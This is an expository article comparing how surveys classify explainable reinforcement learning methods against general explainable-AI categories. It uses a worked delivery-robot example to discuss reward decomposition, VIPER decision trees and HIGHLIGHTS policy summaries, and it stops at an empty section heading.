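# Explainable reinforcement learning and explainable AI: competing classifications and what they change

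## Reinforcement learning, explainable AI and what is in dispute

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for the immediate result of each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Agents trained this way play Atari games and Go, steer simulated vehicles and control robots. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) is research on making these agents understandable to people. Explainable AI (XAI) has the same aim for all kinds of AI systems.

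Almost everyone who writes on XRL counts it as part of XAI, but they disagree about how much of XAI applies to it. Most of XAI's categories, methods and tests were developed for systems that take one input and return one answer, such as a program that labels photographs. A reinforcement learning agent acts repeatedly, and each action helps determine the situation it faces next. An explanation designed for the photograph labeller may or may not tell people what they want to know about the agent.

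### States, actions and rewards

Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$M = (S, A, T, R, \gamma)$$

$S$ is the set of states the environment can be in, and $A$ is the set of actions the agent can take. The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that step. The discount factor $\gamma$ is above 0 and at most 1. Values below 1 reduce the weight of later rewards, while $\gamma = 1$ gives them full weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

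A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent acts: for each state it fixes an action, or a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ for each action. Running the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run. The return is the total reward from a given moment on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. It can be unrolled one step at a time:

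$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

Much of the difficulty of explanation comes from the last term, because the value of an action taken now depends on what the same policy will do later, in states nobody has seen yet.

If someone knows $T$ and $R$ in full, finding a good policy is a planning problem. In reinforcement learning the agent starts without them and has to learn from experience. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, does so by a small correction after every step, which Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives as

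$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate and the old one. The new estimate combines the reward just received with the highest value the agent currently assigns to any action in the next state. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one.

With only a few states, these estimates fit in a table that anyone can read. Atari games have too many possible screens for a table, so a neural network replaces the table, or the policy itself, and the network cannot be read in the same way. Even the people who built the system may not know why it acted as it did. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, recall the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which surprised Lee and the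 commentators. David Silver, a researcher at DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, reportedly did not know why the program had played the move until he went back to its calculations.

### A robot that charges first

Take an invented case small enough to work out by hand. A delivery robot has a parcel on board and a low battery. It can deliver at once, with a 60% chance of success, worth +10, and a 40% chance of a breakdown, worth −20. Or it can charge first, which costs three extra steps at −1 each and makes the +10 certain. There is no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), so the two action values are

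$$Q(\text{low battery}, \text{deliver}) = 0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-20) = -2$$

$$Q(\text{low battery}, \text{charge}) = -1 - 1 - 1 + 10 = 7$$

The policy picks the action with the higher value. The robot charges, the parcel is late, and the customer asks why.

Several answers are true: the battery was low, charging had an expected return of 7 while delivering at once had one of −2, and the robot always charges when its battery is in that state. The first describes a feature of the input, the second the consequences of two actions, and the third a consistent pattern in the policy. Immediate delivery would have worked six times in ten, earning 10 rather than 7, so the customer cannot check any of these answers against the outcome of a single run.

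Charging would be the better action even with no breakdown penalty, because immediate delivery would then be worth 6, still less than 7. The penalty only widens the gap between the two actions. It is therefore a mistake to say that the agent charged because breakdowns are heavily penalised, though it is an easy one to make because the explanation seems to fit the numbers.

### The distinctions XAI brought with it

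*Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) describes three distinctions used to classify XAI methods. An *intrinsic* explanation comes from a model designed to be simple enough to read, such as a small decision tree, while a *post-hoc* explanation is produced after training, typically by a second, simpler model built to account for the first. A *local* explanation covers one output, and a *global* explanation covers the whole model. A *model-specific* technique works for only one class of model, while a *model-agnostic* technique works for any, usually because it needs only inputs and outputs.

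Intrinsic and post-hoc approaches both have drawbacks. Puiutta and Veith note that simple, intrinsically interpretable models tend to yield accurate explanations but perform worse, while post-hoc methods preserve the original model's accuracy but make a satisfying simple explanation harder to get. A post-hoc explanation can also be wrong about the model, which is why researchers are interested in fidelity, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the model does.

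These lines made sense for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples to predict a label from an input. Three methods from that setting turn up constantly in XRL:

- LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, produces a short list of weighted features for one prediction, taken from a simple model fitted to the classifier's behaviour near that input.
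- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gives every feature a number for one prediction, and the numbers add up to the gap between that prediction and the model's average output.
- A saliency map, as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed it, ranks the pixels of an image by their influence on the score for one class.

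In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare the list with what she knows about flu. All three methods are local. To give a view of the whole model, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed explaining a small, varied set of its predictions.

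As Milani and colleagues explain, this carries over to an agent if the state is treated as the input and the action as the label. The robot is then a classifier that sorts situations into "deliver" and "charge", and LIME would presumably put a large weight on battery level. This treatment leaves out the rewards, the transition probabilities and everything that happens after the action, and much of the dispute is about whether that omission matters.

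### How the two literatures met

People were explaining sequential decisions well before the XAI boom. Expert systems of the 1970s, such as the medical program MYCIN, could print the chain of rules behind a conclusion. In *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) wanted something comparable for MDPs, but found a trace of the computation useless because it was too complex to show to anyone. They argued that explaining a choice in an MDP means explaining why it has the highest expected utility. Their system filled in sentence templates stating how often an action was expected to lead to a rewarding or costly situation, and included just enough of these sentences to prove that the recommended action was better than every alternative.

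They tried this on an MDP that advises students on courses, with transition probabilities drawn from the records of 14,000 undergraduates, and on another that guides people with dementia through washing their hands. For the course adviser, 134 of 182 explanations needed one template and the rest needed two. The handwashing explanations needed between two and six, out of a possible 19. In both cases, the designers specified the transitions and rewards and an algorithm computed the policy from them, so no agent learned by trial and error.

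Deep reinforcement learning removed the conditions that made this possible. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, cite Khan and colleagues and point out that such methods assume an exact model of the MDP and state features a person can read. An agent that learns Atari games from raw pixels provides neither. They found very little work on explaining deep reinforcement learning agents but plenty on image classifiers, so their XRL method adapts saliency maps from XAI. It blurs a small patch of the screen, measures how far the network's scores for the possible actions shift, and repeats this across the frame. They also made a second map for the network's estimate of future return, which has no counterpart in an ordinary image classifier.

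The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded the explainable AI (XAI) programme, which did much to shape both XAI and explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) as they are today. According to the project site XAITK, DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. Milani and colleagues trace the surge of interest in XRL to this programme, which they say "evolved from a narrower focus on supervised learning" to broader tasks.

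DARPA's documents show that any broadening of the programme to include reinforcement learning happened before any team started work. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), which presented the plan to prospective bidders in August 2016, nine months before the launch, already included two challenge areas. One was data analytics, a classification task in which an analyst searches large collections of images, video and other data. The other was autonomy, a reinforcement learning task in which an operator sends a simulated drone on missions. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page confirms that the agency chose the two areas to represent classification and reinforcement learning.

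The two areas also required different explanations. In Gunning's plan, the analytics system explains why it did or did not recommend a particular item, and the analyst decides what to report. The autonomous system explains its behaviour in a review after the mission, and the operator decides which future tasks to hand over to it. Gunning asked for explanations of high-level decisions that would be meaningful to the operator, and excluded low-level motor control. Explanations could also cover planning and control modules alongside the learned policy, so the plan applied to the whole autonomous system, including parts that were not learned. Both areas used the same evaluation framework, which measured user satisfaction, trust, task performance and the user's mental model, including whether the user could predict what the system would do.

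In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha reported in 2019 that six of the eleven teams building systems worked on autonomy, three of them exclusively. One of those three, Oregon State University, where Greydanus and colleagues worked, was studying how useful saliency is for explaining sequential decisions. Another was Carnegie Mellon University, whose project Gunning and Aha describe as "creating a new discipline of explainable RL". DARPA's XAI programme was therefore funding work on what might be a discipline separate from XAI.

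### Where the disagreement lies

There is little dispute that explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) belongs to explainable AI (XAI). Saulières calls XRL "a sub-domain of XAI", *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes it as a relatively new subfield, and even Dazeley and colleagues, who want it explicitly separated, call it a subset.

Saulières finds no consensus on how to classify explainable reinforcement learning methods and proposes a new taxonomy for more than 250 papers. A systematic review, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)*, covers ten earlier reviews and 189 studies from five years and also proposes a new taxonomy.

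One technique is enough to show how far apart the classifications are. In reward decomposition, a designer splits the reward into named parts before training, so that every action value splits in the same way. For the robot the result would be:

| Action | Delivery | Breakdown | Charging steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver at once | 6 | −8 | 0 | −2 |
| Charge first | 10 | 0 | −3 | 7 |

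Puiutta and Veith classify reward decomposition as post-hoc and global. Milani and colleagues group it with explanations drawn from the learning process and the MDP. Saulières discusses it among methods that explain why an agent chose one action in one state. The last classification fits the table best, since the table answers the customer's question about a single choice, and "post-hoc" is an odd label for a method that begins before training. Someone looking for rival methods to compare it with would get a different list from each survey.

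How an explanation is classified is linked to its target, the thing it is meant to explain. Saulières distinguishes three targets: one action, one sequence of interactions, and the policy as a whole. The division into local and global has only two categories, and it is unclear which one covers a sequence such as a single delivery run. The target also affects how an explanation is tested. A person who can say why the robot charged this morning may still be unable to predict what it will do with a half-full battery and two parcels, and a study with questions only about this morning will not reveal that.

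Four views have formed around these questions.

- Explaining a reinforcement learning agent is ordinary XAI, and the existing distinctions and methods apply once states stand in for inputs and actions for outputs.
- XRL belongs within XAI but needs a classification built from the parts of reinforcement learning, such as state features, rewards, training experience and long-run behaviour.
- XRL is a distinct branch of XAI, because an agent pursues goals through linked steps and people need explanations of those goals and links.
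- The proper field is sequential decision-making as a whole, which would put a planned policy like Khan and colleagues' course adviser beside a learned one and make the use of reinforcement learning a secondary matter.

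## The view that explaining a reinforcement learning agent is ordinary explainable AI

People usually ask for an explanation after the agent has been trained. The trained agent is a policy, which maps a state to an action just as a classifier maps an input to a label. If the policy gives each action a probability, those are class probabilities. If the action is a number, such as a steering angle, the policy is a regression model, which XAI also covers. On this view, calling the state an input and the action a label literally describes what the trained network computes.

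This view deliberately leaves out the reward because a policy network does not use it when acting. Suppose one delivery robot was trained with a breakdown penalty of 20 and another with none. Both charge first when the battery is low, because charging has the higher expected return with or without the penalty. If they also choose the same action in every other state, their policies are the same function, and no test of their behaviour could tell them apart. An explanation that mentions the penalty describes how one robot was trained, which a defender of this view can treat as a separate subject. The argument is weaker for agents that act by comparing action values, because their networks compute expected returns before every action.

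*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) treats the policy almost entirely as a classifier. The method starts from one state, changes one variable at a time by the smallest possible amount, and checks which action the policy chooses in each altered state. The connected states where the action stays the same form a "robustness region", and the nearest states where it changes are the "minimal counterfactuals". The search uses only the policy's choice of action, not transitions or rewards, and the altered states need not be ones the agent could ever reach.

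They tried it on Taxi, a small grid world in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger. When the trained taxi was at the passenger's location and chose to pick the passenger up, the region held only three states, which differed in the destination. Moving the taxi or the passenger one step changed the action. When the taxi was still driving towards the passenger, the region held 125 states. An untrained taxi driving into a wall had a region of nine states, larger than the trained taxi's region for a correct pickup. The size of a region therefore measures how stable a decision is, and judging whether that stability is good requires knowledge of the task.

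### Shared categories and two attempts to apply them

A common vocabulary also lets people compare fields. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), which covers models that analyze tissue slides, sorts methods as intrinsic or post-hoc, model-specific or model-agnostic, and local or global. Most methods in that field are post-hoc, model-specific and local. Puiutta and Veith found that post-hoc methods were also much more common in XRL, but with a roughly even split between local and global.

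Such comparisons depend on people using the labels in the same way, and they don't always. The pathology paper counts attention weights, which record how heavily a network draws on each part of its input, as intrinsic because the model computes them itself. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lists attention among post-hoc explanations. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a general framework for XAI methods, calls the distinctions useful for comparing techniques but notes that hybrid methods can fit several labels.

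Puiutta and Veith classified fifteen XRL methods as intrinsic or post-hoc, and as local or global. The three intrinsic methods are policies written as short programs, policies made of fuzzy rules, and hierarchical policies whose sub-tasks have plain descriptions such as "stack blue". The twelve post-hoc methods include policy distillation (training a second model to copy the first), two kinds of tree, and a causal model of an agent playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Both kinds of tree are classed as both local and global, presumably because a person can read the whole tree or follow a single branch.

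Their main finding is that most XRL methods imitate a complex model with a simpler one, and few build a simple model from the start. They reason that reinforcement learning tends to be used on hard problems, and that simplifying a finished policy is apparently easier than learning a simple one. The pattern extends to the methods they call intrinsic. For example, the short programs come from a search that first trains a neural network and then looks for a program that behaves as much like it as possible.

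Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, in *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), made the same distinctions, but used "transparent" instead of "intrinsic" and added a column for the intended audience. Their table also has fifteen entries but, unlike in the other survey, most are transparent. The only two they classify as post-hoc are the Atari saliency maps and a method that searches an agent's history for interesting moments. Only three methods appear in both surveys' tables.

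| Method | Puiutta and Veith | Heuillet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | Post-hoc, global | Transparent, local |
| Causal model of the agent's actions | Post-hoc, local | Transparent, local |
| Interesting moments from the agent's history | Post-hoc, local | Post-hoc, local |

The surveys agree on one of the three. Much of the difference comes from how they classify explanations that an agent learns alongside its policy, as in reward decomposition and the causal model. Heuillet and colleagues call these transparent, while Puiutta and Veith classify both as post-hoc, which fits neither well. Heuillet and colleagues also label the Atari saliency maps global, which is odd because each map covers a single frame.

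These errors do not refute the view, since someone could correct the entries and keep the categories. Heuillet and colleagues also looked to XAI for a practical reason. They found that most XRL methods were tied to one task or algorithm, and they wanted general tools like those LIME and SHAP provide for other models.

### VIPER: a decision tree that imitates a policy

The supervised approach has been developed most fully with surrogate trees. In a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state leads to an action, and each question or final action is a node. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains such a tree to copy a neural network.

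1. Train a network by reinforcement learning in the usual way. This network is the "oracle".
2. Run the oracle for several trajectories and record each state with the action the oracle chose.
3. Give every recorded state a weight, and draw a new dataset in which heavily weighted states turn up more often.
4. Fit a decision tree to that dataset with CART, a standard supervised algorithm.
5. Run the tree in the environment and label each state it reaches with the action the oracle would have taken. Add these examples to the recorded data and return to step 3.
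6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best in cross-validation.

Step 5 comes from DAGGER, an earlier imitation algorithm. A tree makes mistakes the network would not, and these mistakes can lead it into states the network never visited. Labelling those states teaches the tree to recover.

The weight in step 3 is VIPER's own addition:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ if the oracle keeps control, and the second term is the value of the worst available action. For the delivery robot on a low battery,

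$$w(\text{low battery}) = 7 - (-2) = 9$$

If the robot also had to choose between two corridors worth 7 and 6, that state would have a weight of 1. If both states had been recorded equally often, VIPER would sample the low-battery state nine times as often, so the tree would be more likely to get the decision right where a mistake loses more reward.

Bastani and colleagues constructed a small MDP to show why counting mistakes is not enough. It resembles a corridor with a large prize just off a turning near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The oracle walks left and takes the turning. A policy that always goes left agrees with the oracle at every step except the turning, and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the oracle at nearly every step but earns almost as much. Ordinary classification accuracy ranks the first policy far above the second.

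Weighting mistakes let VIPER play Atari Pong perfectly with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAGGER, which treated all mistakes alike, needed 7,967. The trees took seven numbers as input, such as the ball's position and velocity, rather than the screen. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance, so they may still be larger than necessary.

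VIPER turns imitation into classification, but it uses action values, a quantity from reinforcement learning, to weight the states. It is debatable how much this weakens the view that explaining an agent is ordinary explainable AI. Supervised learning also allows some examples to count more than others, and CART works the same way wherever the weights come from. When the oracle supplies only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of action values, and any classifier that outputs probabilities could provide those. The finished tree contains thresholds and actions but no values. Still, the reason for weighting the states is that a bad action can lose reward long afterwards, which is not a problem for a program that labels unrelated photographs.

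### Whether the tree explains the network

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because software can prove facts about them, for example that a controller never loses a game. Some trees are much easier to read than others. A three-node tree can balance a pole on a moving cart, and anyone can read it. Few people could follow a tree with 769 nodes, and the tree for half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, had 9,757.

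A tree can also misrepresent the network it copies. In a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree played perfectly in tests, but a solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The original network did not fail from that position, so anyone who read the tree to learn about the network would have formed a false belief about it. Milani and colleagues note more generally that such an explanation describes the approximation, not the original policy. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) adds that a tree that approximates the expert policy badly also performs badly.

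Every surrogate in XAI carries this risk, so it is no special reason to separate XRL from the rest of XAI. The risk also disappears if people discard the network and run the tree. Milani and colleagues treat VIPER as post-hoc conversion, while Qing and colleagues list it among self-explainable models. They probably differ because VIPER is post-hoc if the tree is used to understand the network and intrinsic if the tree replaces it. Bastani and colleagues meant the tree to be the controller, so the intrinsic label suits their purpose better.

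### What the robot's customer would get

Suppose the robot delivers at once whenever its battery is not low. VIPER's tree would then have a single test, whether the battery is low, with one branch for charging and one for delivering. The whole tree is a global explanation, and the branch the robot followed this morning is a local one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a tree in both ways for a cart-pole controller, with a map of the tree's decision boundaries and a display of the path behind each action. A search like Elashkin and Grumberg's would also show that the robot would have delivered at once if it had had more charge.

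All of this is accurate and would let the customer predict what the robot will do tomorrow, but it doesn't explain why a low battery should delay a parcel. The tree omits the 40% chance of a breakdown and the two expected returns, so a customer who thinks the robot is overcautious can't dispute the reasoning behind the delay.

Qing and colleagues similarly object that XAI's categories ignore important components of reinforcement learning, such as reward and policy, and so cannot cover all XRL methods. They add that XAI deals mainly with prediction from data, while an agent interacts with an environment to maximise reward. They prefer to sort methods by the component each one explains.

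This is unconvincing as a point about coverage. "Intrinsic" and "local" describe the form of an explanation, namely where it comes from and how much it covers. Neither term refers to reward, but neither refers to training labels either, and nobody concludes that they are unfit for classifiers. Both 2020 surveys include reward decomposition, though in different categories. Qing and colleagues themselves divide XRL explanations into intrinsic and extrinsic before they introduce their own categories.

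The objection is stronger as a complaint about usefulness. Puiutta and Veith's post-hoc, global group contains both reward decomposition and policy distillation. Reward decomposition would show the customer that breakdown risk takes 8 points off immediate delivery, while distillation would produce a simpler copy of the policy. These answer different questions, but readers can't tell that from the shared label. A defender could add a column for content, as Heuillet and colleagues added one for audience, but the two sides would then disagree about which column should come first.

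### The scheme in recent work

Researchers still sort interpretation methods into intrinsic and post-hoc, as Hinkenhuis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) do in *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System*. In their system, a reinforcement learning agent selects which of a student's records to pass to a classifier, which predicts whether the student is at risk of failing. The system suits the classifier view unusually well because a teacher wants the prediction explained.

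Surrogate trees are also still common. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) converts policy networks into trees and uses the number of leaves (end nodes) as a proxy for interpretability. *ReShap* (2026) reports how often a tree and two regression models choose the same action as the policy, and separately compares the returns they earn. The second comparison matters because, as the corridor example shows, agreement alone is not enough.

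Some of this work borrows more from reinforcement learning than VIPER did. In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) keep the local and global labels and accept that LIME can be applied to policy networks. They object that ordinary distillation only matches behaviour and disregards action values. Their surrogate divides the states into regions, each with a simple linear rule, and adds regions where the original agent's value network gives the current rule's actions the lowest values.

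The local and global labels fit less well when an explanation covers a stretch of behaviour. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) describe the intrinsic/post-hoc and local/global scheme as commonly used in XRL and call their own method post-hoc. The method splits the trajectories of simulated robots into 20-step segments, groups similar segments, and trains new policies, leaving out one group at a time, to see how the returns change. A segment covers more than one decision but much less than a whole policy. They use trajectories because, they say, a supervised model's output depends on individual data points, while an agent's decision typically results from a sequence of past experiences.

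## The view that the subfield needs a classification built from the parts of reinforcement learning

People who hold the second view treat XRL as part of XAI but sort its methods by the parts of reinforcement learning, such as rewards, training and long-run behaviour.

The best argument for this view is that such a classification reveals gaps. Milani and colleagues sorted a sample of the literature by which part of the agent each method explained. Of the 46 papers in their table, 24 explain actions by features of the current state, much as XAI explains a classifier's label. Nine concern long-term behaviour, and only two trace behaviour to particular training experiences. Dividing the same papers into local and global would have hidden these gaps, because a decision tree and a summary of an agent's typical behaviour can both count as global.

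### The main schemes

Milani and colleagues use three categories in their survey, and they kept them in the 2024 journal version. One, "feature importance", covers explanations of an action in terms of the current state. It includes decision trees because each branch shows which features led to an action. Another, "policy level", covers explanations of long-term behaviour, such as a graph that groups similar states and shows how the agent moves between the groups.

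Their remaining category, "learning process and MDP", covers explanations that refer to the agent's training or to parts of the MDP such as rewards and transitions. One such system might show the user that an action has an 85% chance of completing the task, against 38% for an alternative. Another finds the training experiences whose removal would most change the agent's value estimates. Milani and colleagues note that these methods generally need extra information or extra learning during training, so an engineer has to plan for them before training starts. Many methods in the other two categories work on an agent that has already been trained.

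Qing and colleagues divide the field into four.

- Agent-model methods make the decision-making itself readable, as a decision tree does, or add a separate reasoning mechanism that generates explanations.
- Reward methods split the reward into understandable parts or design an understandable reward from the start.
- State methods measure the influence of past states or current features, or predict future states.
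- Task methods use a hierarchical agent, in which a high-level controller chooses subtasks and low-level controllers carry them out, so that a person can follow the sequence of subtasks.

They also suggest that a beginner at a task would do best with task explanations, while someone who already performs it fairly well could learn from state and reward explanations. They rate reward explanations as requiring knowledge of reinforcement learning, but Milani and colleagues are more hopeful that these explanations can help laypeople. User studies are needed to settle the disagreement.

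Saulières sorts methods by what they explain (an action, a sequence or a policy) and then by how they explain it. The ways of explaining depend on the target. An action, for example, can be explained by the features of the state or by the outcomes the agent expects. Saulières places XAI's distinctions between intrinsic and post-hoc methods, and between model-specific and model-agnostic ones, under "how". The local/global distinction largely becomes part of "what", since a local explanation covers an action and a global one covers a policy, while sequences have their own category.

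This is a compromise with the view that XRL is ordinary XAI, because it keeps most of the old vocabulary but demotes it to the second column.

Qing and colleagues describe the categories in George Vouros's 2022 survey of explainable deep reinforcement learning as agent preference and goal influence, while Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, list them as outcome, policy and objectives. Bekkemoen's 2024 review, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XRL)*, starts from the people who want the explanation and connects methods to their questions, such as how to get the agent to do a particular thing. The delivery company might ask that about its robot, and a list of the features behind this morning's decision would answer it only in part.

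### Reward decomposition

All three of the newer schemes separate reward decomposition from policy distillation, which Puiutta and Veith had given the same labels. Written out, the split of the reward into named kinds carries over to the action value:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} R_c(s,a) \qquad\qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{c \in C} Q_c^\pi(s,a)$$

Here $C$ is the set of reward kinds, and $Q_c^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from rewards of kind $c$ alone. The second equation follows from the first because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

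It holds only if every term describes the same policy. Suppose that, for the delivery robot on a low battery, each term were instead calculated for the action that maximizes it. Charging would maximize the delivery and breakdown terms, at 10 and 0, but immediate delivery would maximize the charging-steps term, at 0. The terms would add up to 10, although no policy has an expected return above 7 from that state.

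To explain a choice, the system compares two actions term by term. With the robot's terms in the order delivery, breakdown and charging steps, the advantage of charging over immediate delivery is

$$\Delta = (10 - 6,\;\; 0 - (-8),\;\; -3 - 0) = (4,\; 8,\; -3)$$

and the total is 9. Saulières credits this comparison, called a reward difference explanation, to Erwig and colleagues (2018) and Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019). The robot's customer finally gets a reason for the delay: charging makes delivery more likely and removes the risk of a breakdown, and together these are worth more than the three lost steps. The tree that VIPER extracted could not have provided this.

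The comparison becomes hard to read when there are many kinds of reward, so the same researchers proposed a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation. It keeps the smallest set of advantages that outweighs the disadvantages, and selects the important disadvantages in a similar way. Charging has one disadvantage, worth 3, which either advantage outweighs by itself, so the system could show the customer only the 8 points for breakdown. This can make a sufficient reason look like a necessary one. The customer would probably conclude that the robot charged because of the breakdown penalty, although it would have charged without one.

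The terms also combine the probability of a loss with its size. A 40% chance of losing 20 and an 8% chance of losing 100 both give −8, but a customer might feel differently about the two. Telling them apart would require a method that reports probabilities.

Milani and colleagues raise the more practical problem that reward decomposition shows trade-offs between kinds of reward, but not what to change if an estimate looks wrong. They suggest combining it with a method that identifies the training experiences behind each estimate. If a finished robot's reward was never split, an engineer could estimate each kind of reward by running the policy many times. Those estimates would describe the reward the policy receives, but the robot would not have used them to choose its actions.

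Reward decomposition has become the standard way to explain an action by its expected reward, and eight of the ten papers that Saulières lists under that heading use it. Qing and colleagues also use the name for methods that divide a team's reward among its agents according to how much each contributed. The robot's table instead divides the expected reward by kind.

### HIGHLIGHTS and the summary of a policy

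Reward decomposition explains one choice at a time. A manager deciding whether to buy fifty delivery robots would rather know how they behave in general, but cannot watch thousands of runs. Dan Amir and Ofra Amir designed HIGHLIGHTS (2018) for such cases. It selects a few short clips of the agent at moments when its choice matters.

The algorithm measures the importance of a state by the gap between the best and the worst action available there:

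$$I(s) = \max_a Q^\pi(s,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s,a)$$

For the robot, this gives 9 when its battery is low and 1 when it chooses a corridor, the same numbers as VIPER's weights. HIGHLIGHTS would rank the low-battery state higher and include the states just before and after it, so the manager sees how the robot got there and what happened next.

This formula matches VIPER's, except that VIPER's has $V(s)$ in place of $\max_a Q(s,a)$. The two terms are equal if the policy is greedy, meaning that it always takes the action with the highest value. VIPER uses the result to choose which examples a decision tree should learn from, while this method uses it to choose what a person should watch. Readers would not see this connection from the ordinary XAI vocabulary, which is a point in favour of sorting methods by the reinforcement learning quantities they use.

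A robot that runs low on battery every morning would fill its summary with nearly identical clips. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, deals with this by comparing each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and keeping only the more important of the two.

Importance in this sense depends heavily on the worst action, even if the agent would never take it. Suppose the robot could also drive down a staircase, with an action value of −100. A state beside the staircase where the best action had a value of 7 would have an importance of 107, far above the battery decision. The manager would see many clips of the robot passing staircases without incident, which may be what a safety inspector wants, but the manager would learn little about deliveries from them.

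In a related criticism, Milani and colleagues note that such measures favour extreme situations, which is useful where mistakes have serious consequences, but that the resulting clips do not show how the agent's behaviours fit together. In a complex environment, the chosen moments may be so far apart that the viewer cannot connect them. HIGHLIGHTS also does not explain the agent's choices, so a manager who sees the robot turn towards the charger has to guess why.

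Another method summarises a policy by listing the landmarks an agent must reach on the way to its goal and the order in which it must reach them. Two of the papers Saulières reviews compare two policies by finding the states where their expected performance or preferred actions differ most. Such a comparison could help the manager if a software update changed the robot's behaviour.

### Where the schemes disagree

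Another method, EDGE, is a good test of the schemes because it explains a whole episode. As Saulières describes it, EDGE learns to predict an episode's final reward and identifies the time steps that mattered most. After a lost game of Pong, for instance, it marks the moments that contributed most to the defeat.

| Method | Milani and colleagues | Qing and colleagues | Saulières |
|---|---|---|---|
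| VIPER | Feature importance | Agent model | Policy |
| Atari saliency maps | Feature importance | State | Action |
| Reward decomposition | Learning process and MDP | Reward | Action |
| HIGHLIGHTS | Policy level | Not classified | Policy |
| EDGE | Learning process and MDP | State | Sequence |

Two schemes could use different names for the same groups, so a better way to compare them is by which methods they group together. Milani and colleagues group VIPER with the saliency maps, and reward decomposition with EDGE. Qing and colleagues group the saliency maps with EDGE. Saulières groups VIPER with HIGHLIGHTS, and the saliency maps with reward decomposition. No two methods in the table share a category in more than one scheme.

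These five are a varied selection, and the three schemes do group more similar methods together. For example, all three put saliency maps in the same group as attention mechanisms.

Much of the disagreement comes from whether surveys classify methods by explanation target or explanation source, a distinction that Rachum and colleagues borrow from the philosophy of science. The target is what is being explained, and the source is the information used to explain it. Reward decomposition has an action as its target and the reward as its source. Saulières classifies it by target, while the other two surveys classify it by source. Qing and colleagues say they sort methods by the "central target of explanation", but their reward category is mostly a list of sources. In the customer's case, the delay was the target and the reward was part of the source.

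The same distinction resolves the disagreement over the causal model of a StarCraft II player, which the two 2020 surveys also classified differently. Milani and colleagues list it under learning process and MDP, Qing and colleagues under agent model, and Saulières under action. It explains an action using a model of how actions affect the game, so each classification reflects a real feature of it.

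VIPER is harder to classify because its target depends on whether a person reads one branch of the tree or all of it. Saulières acknowledges this and chooses "policy" because the tree is the main product and the explanation of an action is derived from it. Milani and colleagues choose the action because a person can ask which features led to any given action. Their choice is defensible because the tree omits important information about long-term behaviour. It gives the robot's action in every state but contains no transitions, so it does not show which states the robot will pass through or in what order.

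One weakness of Saulières's scheme is that it counts a readable MDP as a way of explaining a policy, even when only the reward function is readable. In one example, a small tree shows how much reward a simulated car receives in different situations. A person can learn from the tree what the designers wanted or what the car was trained to seek, but a badly trained car could have the same tree and drive into obstacles. Milani and colleagues leave out papers that explain only the environment, which seems the better decision.

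### Whether the categories overlap

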